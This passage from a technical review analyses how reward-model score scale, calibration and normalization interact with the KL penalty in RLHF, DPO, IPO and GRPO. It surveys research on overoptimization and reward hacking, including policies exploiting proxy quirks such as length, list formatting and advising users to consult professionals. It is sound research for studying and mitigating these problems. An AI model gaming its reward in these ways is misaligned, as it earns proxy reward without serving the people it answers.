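Dividing the scores by T makes the best policy proportional to π_ref · e^(r/(Tβ)). With T = 4.5, training on calibrated scores with β = 0.05 is equivalent to training on raw scores with β = 0.225. Calibration therefore doesn't improve the policy for a developer who carefully tunes β for one reward model, but it helps when the reward model changes. Without it, a β that worked for the old model may be several times too weak for the new one, and a comparison of two reward models at the same β partly compares their scales.

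*Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) shows that when language models judge pairs of texts, adjusting their probabilities with a temperature rescales the fitted Bradley-Terry scores linearly, so the ranking stays the same. Temperature scaling also removed almost all of the measured miscalibration, although the researchers chose the temperatures to minimize that same measure on the evaluation dataset. The best temperature differed between attributes of a text, so a judge of several attributes may need several temperatures. The Qwen2.5 judges ranked texts better than the others but were more overconfident, a problem that temperature scaling can correct.

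A fitted temperature also can't restore detail lost to rounding. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* gives the example of Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities rounded to two decimals and, about three quarters of the time, puts exactly 1.00 on one option. No temperature changes a probability of exactly 1, so developers should store a reward model's raw scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that one global fit misses differences between prompts, such as coding questions and creative writing. It also warns that the fit goes out of date during policy training. The reward model stays fixed, but the policy starts to write different responses, and the old temperature may be wrong for them.

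The same guide describes isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to observed win rates, so it can correct errors that multiplying every gap by the same factor cannot. Such a correction is hard to use in policy training if it applies to the gaps between scores. Suppose it leaves gaps of 2 unchanged but shrinks gaps of 4 to 3. If A scores 2 above B, and B scores 2 above C, the corrected gap between A and C is 3, but the two smaller gaps still add up to 4, so no set of scores has all three gaps.

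### How well calibrated reward models are

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by predicted probability, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. For preference pairs, they should include each pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* (2026) does, because a dataset that always lists the preferred response first would otherwise contain only wins.

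*RewardUQ* compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, using base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three training datasets. The ECE on RewardBench was typically below 0.10. All models trained for one epoch, so this fits the earlier argument that unseen labels restrain the gaps. But the researchers had discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data. The result is therefore evidence that developers can obtain fairly calibrated reward models by selecting for calibration, and weaker evidence about models chosen for accuracy alone. A model can also have a low ECE when its predictions carry little information. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, and were slightly overconfident when they favoured one response.

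*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each test item has four responses, one of them correct, and a model's scores imply a probability that each response is the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

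Part of this relation follows from how ECE is calculated. Suppose a model's scores are so inflated that it gives its top-scoring response a probability of nearly 100% every time. Thies and colleagues pool the predictions for all four responses, so this model's ECE would be about half its error rate. Among such models, the most accurate would always have the lowest ECE, even though all were equally overconfident. Fitting a temperature to each model before the comparison would remove much of this effect. The published formula also has a problem. It divides each response's score by the sum of the four scores, but Bradley-Terry scores need to be exponentiated first, because raw scores can be negative and their ratios depend on the arbitrary offset. If the computation followed the formula as printed, the ECE values would mean little.

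*WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.76% for its reward model on RM-Bench's normal comparisons, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. The researchers trained the model on conversations between users and chatbots, using ordinal regression instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. They converted reward gaps into confidence with σ(a · gap + b), fitting a and b on half of the test data. Since a plays the role of 1/T, the 2.76% is the error left after correcting the scale. It shows that accuracy rose predictably with the gap, but not whether the original scale was right.

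*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* measures calibration for ratings of good, normal and bad. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter baseline, 10.6% for the paper's reward model and 5.2% after training with grades. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.0% and then to 90.9%. Training with grades cut both the error rate and the ECE by about half, so it may have improved calibration mainly by improving accuracy.

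None of these measurements tracks one reward model's calibration over a long training run, which would show scale drift directly. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on policy training to future work, and *RewardUQ* excludes it by design.

### Certain preferences and the KL penalty

Azar and colleagues use the formula for the best policy to show that the KL penalty can fail. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry gap is infinite, as shown earlier. The best policy then gives B a probability of zero for every β, provided the reference policy sometimes produces A. The same happens if the data contain only one judgement between A and B and it favours A, even if only 80% of people prefer A.

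They trace the problem to the log odds. Their general objective rewards a policy with Ψ(p), where p is the probability that people prefer its response to one from a fixed sampling policy, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. They prove that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and Ψ is the log odds, the best policy is the same as in ordinary RLHF. But the log odds give great weight to near-certain preferences. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the reward, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%.

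In practice, the extreme result does not occur because reward-model training stops at finite gaps. Azar and colleagues call this underfitting and consider it crucial for keeping the policy near the reference policy. If so, the length and settings of reward-model training help determine how strong the KL penalty is. When two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better one a probability of 99% if training stops at a gap of 4.6, and 99.99% if it continues to a gap of 9.2.

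DPO has no separate reward model whose training could stop early. Its loss on a preference pair is −log σ(βh), where

h = log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))

and A is the preferred response. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with h as the gap and 1/β as the temperature. Since no temperature gives the plain loss a finite optimum on separable data, no β does so for DPO. If training could move h directly, in the units of the single-pair example, h would be 46 after 10,000 steps at β = 0.1 and 9.2 at β = 1. After a million steps it would be 92 and 14. A larger β slows the policy's departure from the reference policy but doesn't stop it.

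Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three possible responses, where A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They trained policies for 18,000 steps with Adam and repeated each run with ten seeds. DPO learned to always choose A at every KL penalty strength β they tried. The policy had one adjustable number per response, and Adam's learning rates summed to 180 over the run, so training could get very close to the limit of always choosing A. Fine-tuning a language model usually stops much earlier, which gives DPO some of the protection that an underfitted reward model gives RLHF.

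They also argue that DPO would reduce to zero the probability of any response that never won, which is more common when there are many responses and few comparisons. The theory supports this for a response that lost at least once. But the dataset printed for their experiment contains only comparisons between A and B, each of which won once. C does not appear in the loss, so neither DPO nor their own method should have changed its probability. The reported fall in C's probability makes sense only if the actual data included a loss for C.

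### A squared loss with a finite target

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log odds with the probability. The reward for a response becomes its chance of beating a response from the sampling policy, or from the reference policy in the version given by *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025). This chance lies between 0 and 1, so no reward gap can exceed 1 and the KL penalty always has some effect. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise says that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term, whereas IPO's preferences are bounded.

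Suppose A and B are the only responses, and the reference and sampling policies each choose them equally often. If everyone prefers A, it beats a sampled response 75% of the time, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, and B does so 25% of the time. With these win rates as rewards, the gap is 0.5, and the best policy chooses A with probability σ(0.5/β). This is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. The Bradley-Terry reward would give 100% in all three cases.

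IPO needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. Each recorded comparison enters a squared loss twice, with a target of 1/β for h in the recorded order and a target of 0 in the reverse order. The sum (h − 1/β)² + h² is smallest halfway between the targets, so up to a constant the loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²

Once h exceeds 1/(2β), the gradient reverses and pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. If annotators disagree, opposing labels lower the best value of h further:

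| Share preferring A | Bradley-Terry reward gap | Best policy, β = 1 | IPO reward gap | Best policy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 0.25 | 56% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99% | 0.49 | 62% |
| 100% | infinite | 100% | 0.50 | 62% |

The same β therefore gives a much stronger penalty in IPO than in DPO, so developers can't reuse a value from one in the other.

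IPO gives all pairs with a single label the same target, 1/(2β), however strong the preference was. Label smoothing and the squared-error loss in the Skywork comparison share this drawback.

The rewards also depend on which responses are used for comparison. If A always beats B, both always beat C, and the sampling policy picks C 90% of the time, then A and B win nearly every comparison and their rewards differ by only 0.05. With equal sampling, they differ by 0.33. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's explicit solution to study how the choice of sampling policy changes the result. IPO makes the reward scale depend on how the developers collected the comparisons instead of how long they trained the model.

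Another objection, from *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), is that IPO limits the ratio between two responses' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability near its reference value. Both could fall a thousandfold, with the lost probability going to responses that nobody compared, and the loss wouldn't change. Azar and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem. They prove that the loss has a unique minimum when the sampling policy covers every response that the reference policy can produce, and show that otherwise there can be infinitely many solutions.

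A finite target can also leave the preferred response less likely than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's target adds a fixed amount to the reference policy's log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by log odds of 10 and β = 0.1, the target adds 5, so the trained policy still favours the rejected response by 5. This is a defect if the aim is to rank every pair correctly, but a KL penalty is meant to stop one judgement from overriding a strong prior.

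### Normalizing rewards during policy training

Most developers who train a policy against a reward model don't fit a temperature. They divide the scores by some measure of their spread, which needs no preference labels. The table gives the drift that each common method removes and the effective β, meaning the KL weight that would lead to the same policy if the scores were left raw:

| Method | Drift removed | Effective β |
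|---|---|---|
| Subtract one constant from all scores | average offset | β |
| Divide by the initial model's standard deviation, s₀ | uniform growth | β · s₀ |
| Divide by a running standard deviation, s_t | uniform growth | β · s_t, changing during training |
| Divide the reward after subtracting the KL penalty | none | β |
| Subtract the mean of each prompt's group | each prompt's offset | β |
| GRPO: also divide by the group's standard deviation, s_x | each prompt's offset, uniform growth and uneven growth between prompts | β · s_x, different for each prompt |

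If every score grows by a factor of c, the standard deviations grow by the same factor. The effective β then also rises by a factor of c, which cancels the inflation. None of these methods corrects for scores that grow unevenly across different kinds of pairs.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (OpenAI, 2019) shifted and scaled the reward so that the initial model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The divisor s₀ then stays fixed, so the strength of the KL penalty doesn't change as the policy learns. But the standard deviation is usually taken over many prompts, so it includes the arbitrary offsets between them. If scores within each prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the prompts' offsets have a standard deviation of 3, the total standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16. Dividing by it makes the gaps within each prompt about a third as wide as they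 would be if the offsets were equal. Two reward models with identical preferences could therefore produce different policies at the same β. Subtracting each prompt's mean before computing the standard deviation avoids this.

A running standard deviation tracks the current policy's scores, which usually become more similar as the policy learns to avoid bad responses. If the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5, the same raw reward gap becomes four times as large after normalization, and the effective β falls to a quarter. The KL penalty therefore weakens late in training, when the policy has moved furthest from the responses the reward model was trained on.

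The effect of dividing the score also depends on when it is done. Çağatan and Akgün describe the common practice of subtracting a KL penalty, β · log(π/π_ref), from each response's score and training on the result. Dividing the score before this subtraction changes the balance between reward and KL penalty, while dividing the result scales both equally and so affects only the step size. Normalizing advantages, which measure how much better a response did than expected, also affects only the step size if the advantages already include the KL penalty.

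The TRL training library offers several of these options for PPO, and a reply in *Reward Model reward value range*, a Hugging Face forum discussion, recommends them. The reply correctly stresses that only the ratio of reward scale to KL weight matters, but it wrongly advises adjusting β by 1/a after multiplying the rewards by a. Keeping the policy unchanged requires multiplying β by a as well. Dividing β by a would have the same effect as multiplying the original rewards by a² and leaving β unchanged.

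The same reply recommends an adaptive controller, which raises β when the measured KL divergence exceeds a target and lowers it when the divergence is too small. This cancels uniform growth in the scores without measuring them, because inflated rewards increase the divergence, which raises β. The controller limits only the average divergence, so a prompt with inflated rewards can still account for most of it.

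GRPO goes furthest by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt's group of responses. This would fix the problem in the two-prompt example above, but it erases real differences between prompts. If a prompt has only two possible responses, whose scores differ by Δ, and the policy writes the better one with probability p, the scores have a standard deviation of Δ · √(p(1 − p)). The normalized gap is therefore 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 50% and about 10 at p = 99%, regardless of Δ.

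GRPO normally keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss and divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. As the policy comes to favor the better response, that standard deviation shrinks, so the penalty must balance a wider normalized reward gap. This effect is limited because groups in which all responses are the same provide no reward signal. With eight responses per group, β = 0.05 and two possible responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, the balance lies at log odds of about 53 for the better response, which is practically certainty, whether the raw reward gap is 0.01 or 10. Without the division, a gap of 0.01 would give the better response a probability of only 55%. GRPO can therefore train the policy hard on differences that are mostly noise in the reward model when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good.

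## Does score inflation make overoptimization worse?

A policy overoptimizes when its gold reward stalls or falls while its proxy reward keeps rising. Inflated scores could make this worse by moving the policy further from the reference policy, or by lowering the gold reward it earns at a given distance. Developers can correct the extra distance by raising β or stopping training earlier, but a lower gold reward at the same distance would be harder to fix.

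If training reaches the best policy for its objective, multiplying every score by the same factor is equivalent to lowering the KL penalty coefficient β. It changes only how far the policy moves along the curve of gold reward against KL divergence. Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s under the reference policy. The best policy then has a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so tripling every score makes the divergence nine times as large.

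### Gold reward at increasing distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, then optimized against each proxy using best-of-n or PPO and tracked the gold reward.

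Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly errors in the proxy eat into them. For best-of-n the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to that point, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher.

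These curves show how costly a wrong scale could be. In the normal-score example, d is proportional to the size of the scores. Suppose a developer has tuned β so that the policy lands exactly on the peak of the reinforcement-learning curve, and then switches to a reward model with the same rankings but scores c times as large. The policy keeps a share c(1 − ln c) of the peak gain:

| Scores multiplied by | KL divergence multiplied by | Share of the peak gold gain |
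|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |
| 4.5 | 20 | below zero |

Scores that are too large do more damage than scores that are too small by the same factor. In the last row, which uses the factor of 4.5 from the earlier overfitted model, the policy ends up worse than before training. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it assumes that training reaches the best policy and because Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to runs without a KL penalty.

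In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient, β, while keeping the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy and reward model. The gold reward depended only on the distance the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping earlier would. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance without raising the gold reward. Inflating all scores uniformly is equivalent to reducing β, so it should not lower the gold reward at a given distance. They warn that their finding about the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

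They didn't vary the scale of the scores directly. They rescaled the proxy scores for comparison only after the runs, and argue that the timing probably made no difference because Adam cancels a constant factor in the loss. That is reasonable for their main runs, which had no KL penalty, but wouldn't hold for a run with a fixed penalty.

They also trained some proxies for four epochs instead of one. The gold score didn't change, while one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially. Since the labels contained no noise, the extra epochs probably widened the score gaps a good deal. The result suggests the extra epochs left the ranking intact, but it can't rule out harm from the wider gaps, because neither best-of-n nor PPO without a KL penalty is very sensitive to the scale of the scores.

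### Overoptimization in best-of-n

Gold reward rose and then fell under best-of-n, which uniform inflation can't affect, so ranking errors are enough to cause overoptimization. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the curves for best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike, though PPO peaked at a higher gold reward. So the same ranking errors probably cause much of the overoptimization in PPO.

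Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy reward still raises the gold reward on average. When the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, the gold reward rises by half as much as the proxy on average. The fall requires errors that get worse as the policy's answers become less like the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers because longer answers were better in its training data. A policy can then lengthen its answers well past the point where this helps.

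In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) also attribute overoptimization to features that don't reflect human preferences. They add a compressed internal representation to the reward model and find that, in this representation, exploitative responses lie far from the initial policy's responses. That distance marks them as unfamiliar regardless of how large their scores are.

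*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold reward, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but didn't remove overoptimization.

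In their 2026 revision of these scaling laws, Aouad and colleagues prove a limit on gold reward that doesn't involve the proxy's scale. They assume that gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. After M comparisons, a policy with KL divergence K can gain at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part of the bound with K comes from the fact that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The other part comes from the small number of responses in the data. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, increasing the KL divergence beyond 6.4 doesn't raise the bound. The bound applies to every way of using the comparisons, including any rescaling of the scores.

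Their experiments compared best-of-n with a method that reweights 8,192 sampled responses by e^(r/β), which approximates the best KL-penalised policy. Only reweighting uses the sizes of the scores, but the peak gold reward grew in proportion to the square root of log M with both methods. For the smallest proxy trained on noiseless labels, the fits explained 99.2% and 99.1% of the variation. This is only mild evidence that the sizes of the scores did little harm, because one method could follow the same trend as the other and still peak lower.

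### Rare responses with extreme scores

Uneven inflation could do more damage, particularly if rare responses receive enormous scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study when such scores make the KL penalty ineffective. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. They prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

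The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scores above it to c/t. The average score then rises by at least about c, because the boosted responses score more than t. The KL cost is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero. Take scores that exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1, and set c = 1:

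| Threshold t | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.01 |

If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a rise of 1.5 would require a KL divergence of at least 1.5.

When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model and true quality is light-tailed, a policy's score can grow without limit while its true quality stays at the reference level. The theorem doesn't show that training would produce such a policy.

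Uniform inflation can't create a heavy tail, because multiplying light-tailed scores by a constant leaves them light-tailed. Uneven growth can create one; for example, cubing a normally distributed score makes it heavy-tailed. Cubing also preserves every ranking, so best-of-n would be unaffected, but the KL penalty could fail.

Real reward models don't seem to meet the theorem's heavy-tail condition. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. Scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but a language model almost never writes random tokens. A model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can't strictly have a heavy-tailed score distribution, so what matters in practice is whether the distribution looks heavy-tailed over the range a policy can reach.

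The team also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its probability under Llama 2 was about e^(−1340). A policy that generated this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but raise its average score by only 0.02. To outweigh the KL penalty, a response must therefore have both a high score and a high enough probability under the reference policy.

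Uniform inflation would weaken this protection. The sequence would dominate the best policy only if its advantage of 1.9, divided by β, exceeded 1,340, which requires β below about 0.0014. At β = 0.05, the scores would have to be about 35 times as large. Even then, ordinary training would be unlikely to find the sequence, since it learns from responses the policy actually writes. A more powerful search might find worse outliers than this one.

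Light tails don't guarantee good results either. If the error is independent of true quality, the factor e^(r/β) splits into separate factors for quality and error. The best policy then favours quality exactly as strongly as it would without the error, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality then grows without limit as β falls, provided that quality and error are both light-tailed and quality has no upper bound.

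Independence is essential to this result, and a counterexample in the paper shows what uneven errors can do without it. True quality V follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact when V is above 1 or below −1, but between those values it contains a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Selecting only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold gives these averages:

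| Threshold | Average true quality | Average with an exact proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 3.28 |

Stricter selection makes the results worse over this range because a growing share of the selected responses are mediocre ones whose errors happened to raise their scores. The paper gives 0 as the limit of true quality for very high thresholds. The limit is actually 1, which is still far below what an exact proxy would achieve. Selection by threshold depends only on ranking, so rescaling all the scores wouldn't help. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

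### The cost of compressing scores

Shrinking the scores to prevent these problems can slow training. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Halving every score quarters the variance, which raises this lower bound by about 60%.

Their experiments distinguish how fast the policy learns from whether it learns the right thing. Across six reward models, score variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward after one epoch and at 0.83 with the rise in gold reward. For accuracy on the initial policy's own responses, the correlations with proxy and gold reward gains were −0.76 and −0.28, respectively. These are negative partly because of the choice of models, since one had perfect accuracy and deliberately low variance. An average of variance and accuracy best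 predicted the rise in gold reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy mattered more over longer runs. During the first epochs, some high-variance proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With the proxies, however, the gold reward later levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence. Among the public reward models in the study, the one with the highest variance raised the proxy reward most, but its inaccuracy kept it from raising the gold reward most.

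Because the reward models shared a common scale, these results concern the relative spread of scores, not uniform inflation. The perfectly accurate model ranked responses exactly as the gold reward did but compressed the differences between their scores, and the policy trained with it improved slowly. Penalties and transformations could cause the same problem if they compress score differences among the responses a policy is likely to write.

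### Bounded rewards

A more selective approach compresses only the highest scores, where the reward model is probably least reliable. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score r with

log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a response to the same prompt that counts as good enough. This is the logarithm of the predicted chance of beating that response. Far below r_ref, an extra point of score still adds nearly a full point of reward, but far above it an extra point adds almost nothing. Suppose two responses beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 10. With transformed scores, it multiplies them by 1.01.

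Wang and colleagues trained small reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and optimized a PaLM 2 model with PPO. They set r_ref to the estimated 85th percentile of the initial policy's scores on each prompt for helpfulness, and to the score of a stock refusal for harmlessness. They tried several values of β for each type of reward and compared policies at similar KL divergence, so that no policy gained an advantage by staying closer to the initial policy. The transformed reward required a smaller β to reach the same KL divergence. At every KL divergence, policies trained with it had a higher win rate according to both a larger reward model and a separate PaLM 2 judge.

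The transformation keeps the ranking of responses to each prompt, so a better ranking can't explain the gain. The relative sizes of the score gaps must affect quality at a given distance. Policies trained with raw scores also relied more on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. However, the experiment doesn't show that the large gaps came from too much reward-model training, since even perfectly calibrated log odds would give large rewards for improvements that matter little.

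Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since it only changes the offset for each prompt. Using the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref was worse than using raw scores. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves each prompt's offset arbitrary, but under a nonlinear transform that offset determines which responses' scores get compressed.

The transformation can change best-of-n results when developers add several rewards. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating its reference response on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their summed log odds are equal, but the transformed sum is higher for the first, more balanced response. In tests with up to 191 samples, the transformed sum did better than the plain sum. Scale drift can also change which response wins under a plain sum, because doubling one reward model's scores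 doubles its influence on the total.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use a fully bounded reward, σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy. They compared it with other methods by training Gemma 2 2B with PPO for one epoch. DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate |
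|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Score minus running minimum, divided by running range | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Dividing scores by their standard deviation and dividing them by their range both preserve the ranking at a given moment and the relative sizes of the gaps, yet the first failed completely and the second nearly matched the sigmoid. For several thousand roughly normal scores, the range is about seven or eight standard deviations, so dividing by the range instead of the standard deviation works like making the KL penalty seven or eight times as strong. In a separate test with raw scores, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Much of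 the sigmoid's benefit may therefore come from making rewards smaller relative to β.

Fu and colleagues compare policies after a fixed amount of training instead of at equal KL divergence, and they mention no separate tuning of β for each method when describing the main comparison. The table therefore shows which reward works best under one set of training conditions, but not whether the sigmoid gives better quality at a given KL divergence. The sigmoid's lead of 3.8 points over division by the range is also small, given that each method appears to have had only one training run. Adding a squared penalty during reward-model training didn't help in this comparison, with a win rate of 0%.

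Large rewards may also harm PPO through its critic, the network that predicts future rewards. The critic minimizes squared error, so doubling the rewards quadruples its loss for the same relative mistakes. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was far more stable with the sigmoid, and argue that an unstable critic leads to overly aggressive updates. If so, uniform inflation could lower the gold reward at a given distance by making training noisier. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. That fits their explanation, but the sigmoid may also have helped less because GRPO's usual normalization already removes uniform inflation.

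A bounded reward still depends on the scale of the original scores. If a response beats the reference response by 2, the sigmoid's slope is 0.105 per unit of score. If all scores triple, the gap becomes 6, and the slope per original unit falls to 0.007. The reward then saturates sooner, so real differences between good responses barely change it. A bound also doesn't guarantee much protection at the optimum, since at β = 0.01 a reward gap of 1 can still multiply the odds by e^100. One of the bounded functions Fu and colleagues tried, a steep sigmoid shifted to the right, led to reward hacking later in training.

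### Penalties for uncertainty

Another way to limit extreme scores is to subtract more when the reward model is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward for a response as a probability distribution and derive a cautious replacement for it:

−β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, this equals μ − s²/(2β). It approaches the mean as β grows and the worst possible reward as β shrinks. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It uses the same β for caution and for the KL penalty, and describes this as a simplification.

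With this formula, uniform inflation can change the ranking. Suppose response A's reward has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while B's reward is 1.4 with no uncertainty. At β = 1, A is worth 1.5 and B is worth 1.4. If all scores double, A's mean rises to 4 but its penalty quadruples from 0.5 to 2, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 2.8. Doubling β as well would restore the original order. Uniform scaling usually doesn't affect which response best-of-n selects, but it can when developers rank responses with this formula.

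The normal approximation can also fail badly when scores are large relative to β. Suppose eight reward models in an ensemble give a response a score of 2 and two others give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −1.8, while the approximation gives −11.6, far below the lowest score in the ensemble. Keeping β at 1 and inflating the scores tenfold has the same effect. Scale drift between the models would also distort the variance. If the models ranked all responses the same way but had different scales, they would appear to disagree most about the responses with the most extreme scores.

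### Different paths to the same optimum

At the optimum, uniform inflation changes only how far the policy moves from the reference, but real training can behave differently. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studies reference resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference policy. If every stage reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the policy's probabilities by e^(r/β), so i stages give the same result as using β/i from the start or multiplying every score by i.

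In practice, on a summarization task with a larger reward model as the gold standard, no fixed β matched the gold reward that resets achieved at a given KL divergence. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. They helped in two of the other three settings and made almost no difference in the last. The training path can therefore affect quality at a given KL divergence, even though all paths share the same theoretical optimum.

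A second experiment suggests that the KL penalty does more than mimic early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on general instructions, tuned each method's strength and stopped each run early according to its win rate. With a three-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 44.2% without regularization and 52.8% with a KL penalty. If the penalty helps even with well-timed early stopping, inflated scores that weaken it could do harm that early stopping can't undo. This result disagrees with Gao and colleagues' finding, though Ackermann and colleagues compared the best checkpoints instead of policies at equal distance.

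Their own method, gradient regularization, did better still, at 59.2%. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. This method is also sensitive to scale, because multiplying the rewards by c multiplies the gradient by c and the penalty by c². Inflated scores would therefore strengthen the regularization relative to the reward, whereas they would weaken a KL penalty.

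The theoretical case for the method measures the reward model's accuracy by its Bradley-Terry loss, which combines errors in scale with errors in ranking. If two similar responses have a true gap of 0.5 and the reward model gives them a gap of 4, the excess loss is at least 0.26 even when the ranking is correct. The loss on the policy's own responses fell along with the gradient during training, but this could be due to better rankings, better calibrated gaps or both.

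One of their experiments also shows that a bounded reward can fail. A language model scored answers to grade-school maths problems from 1 to 5, and its mistakes mattered far more than the size of its largest reward. Without regularization, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization.

### Separating scale from ranking

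A clean test of scale has to keep the reward model's ranking fixed. A test of quality at a given distance must also compare policies at equal KL divergence. Few of the experiments do both:

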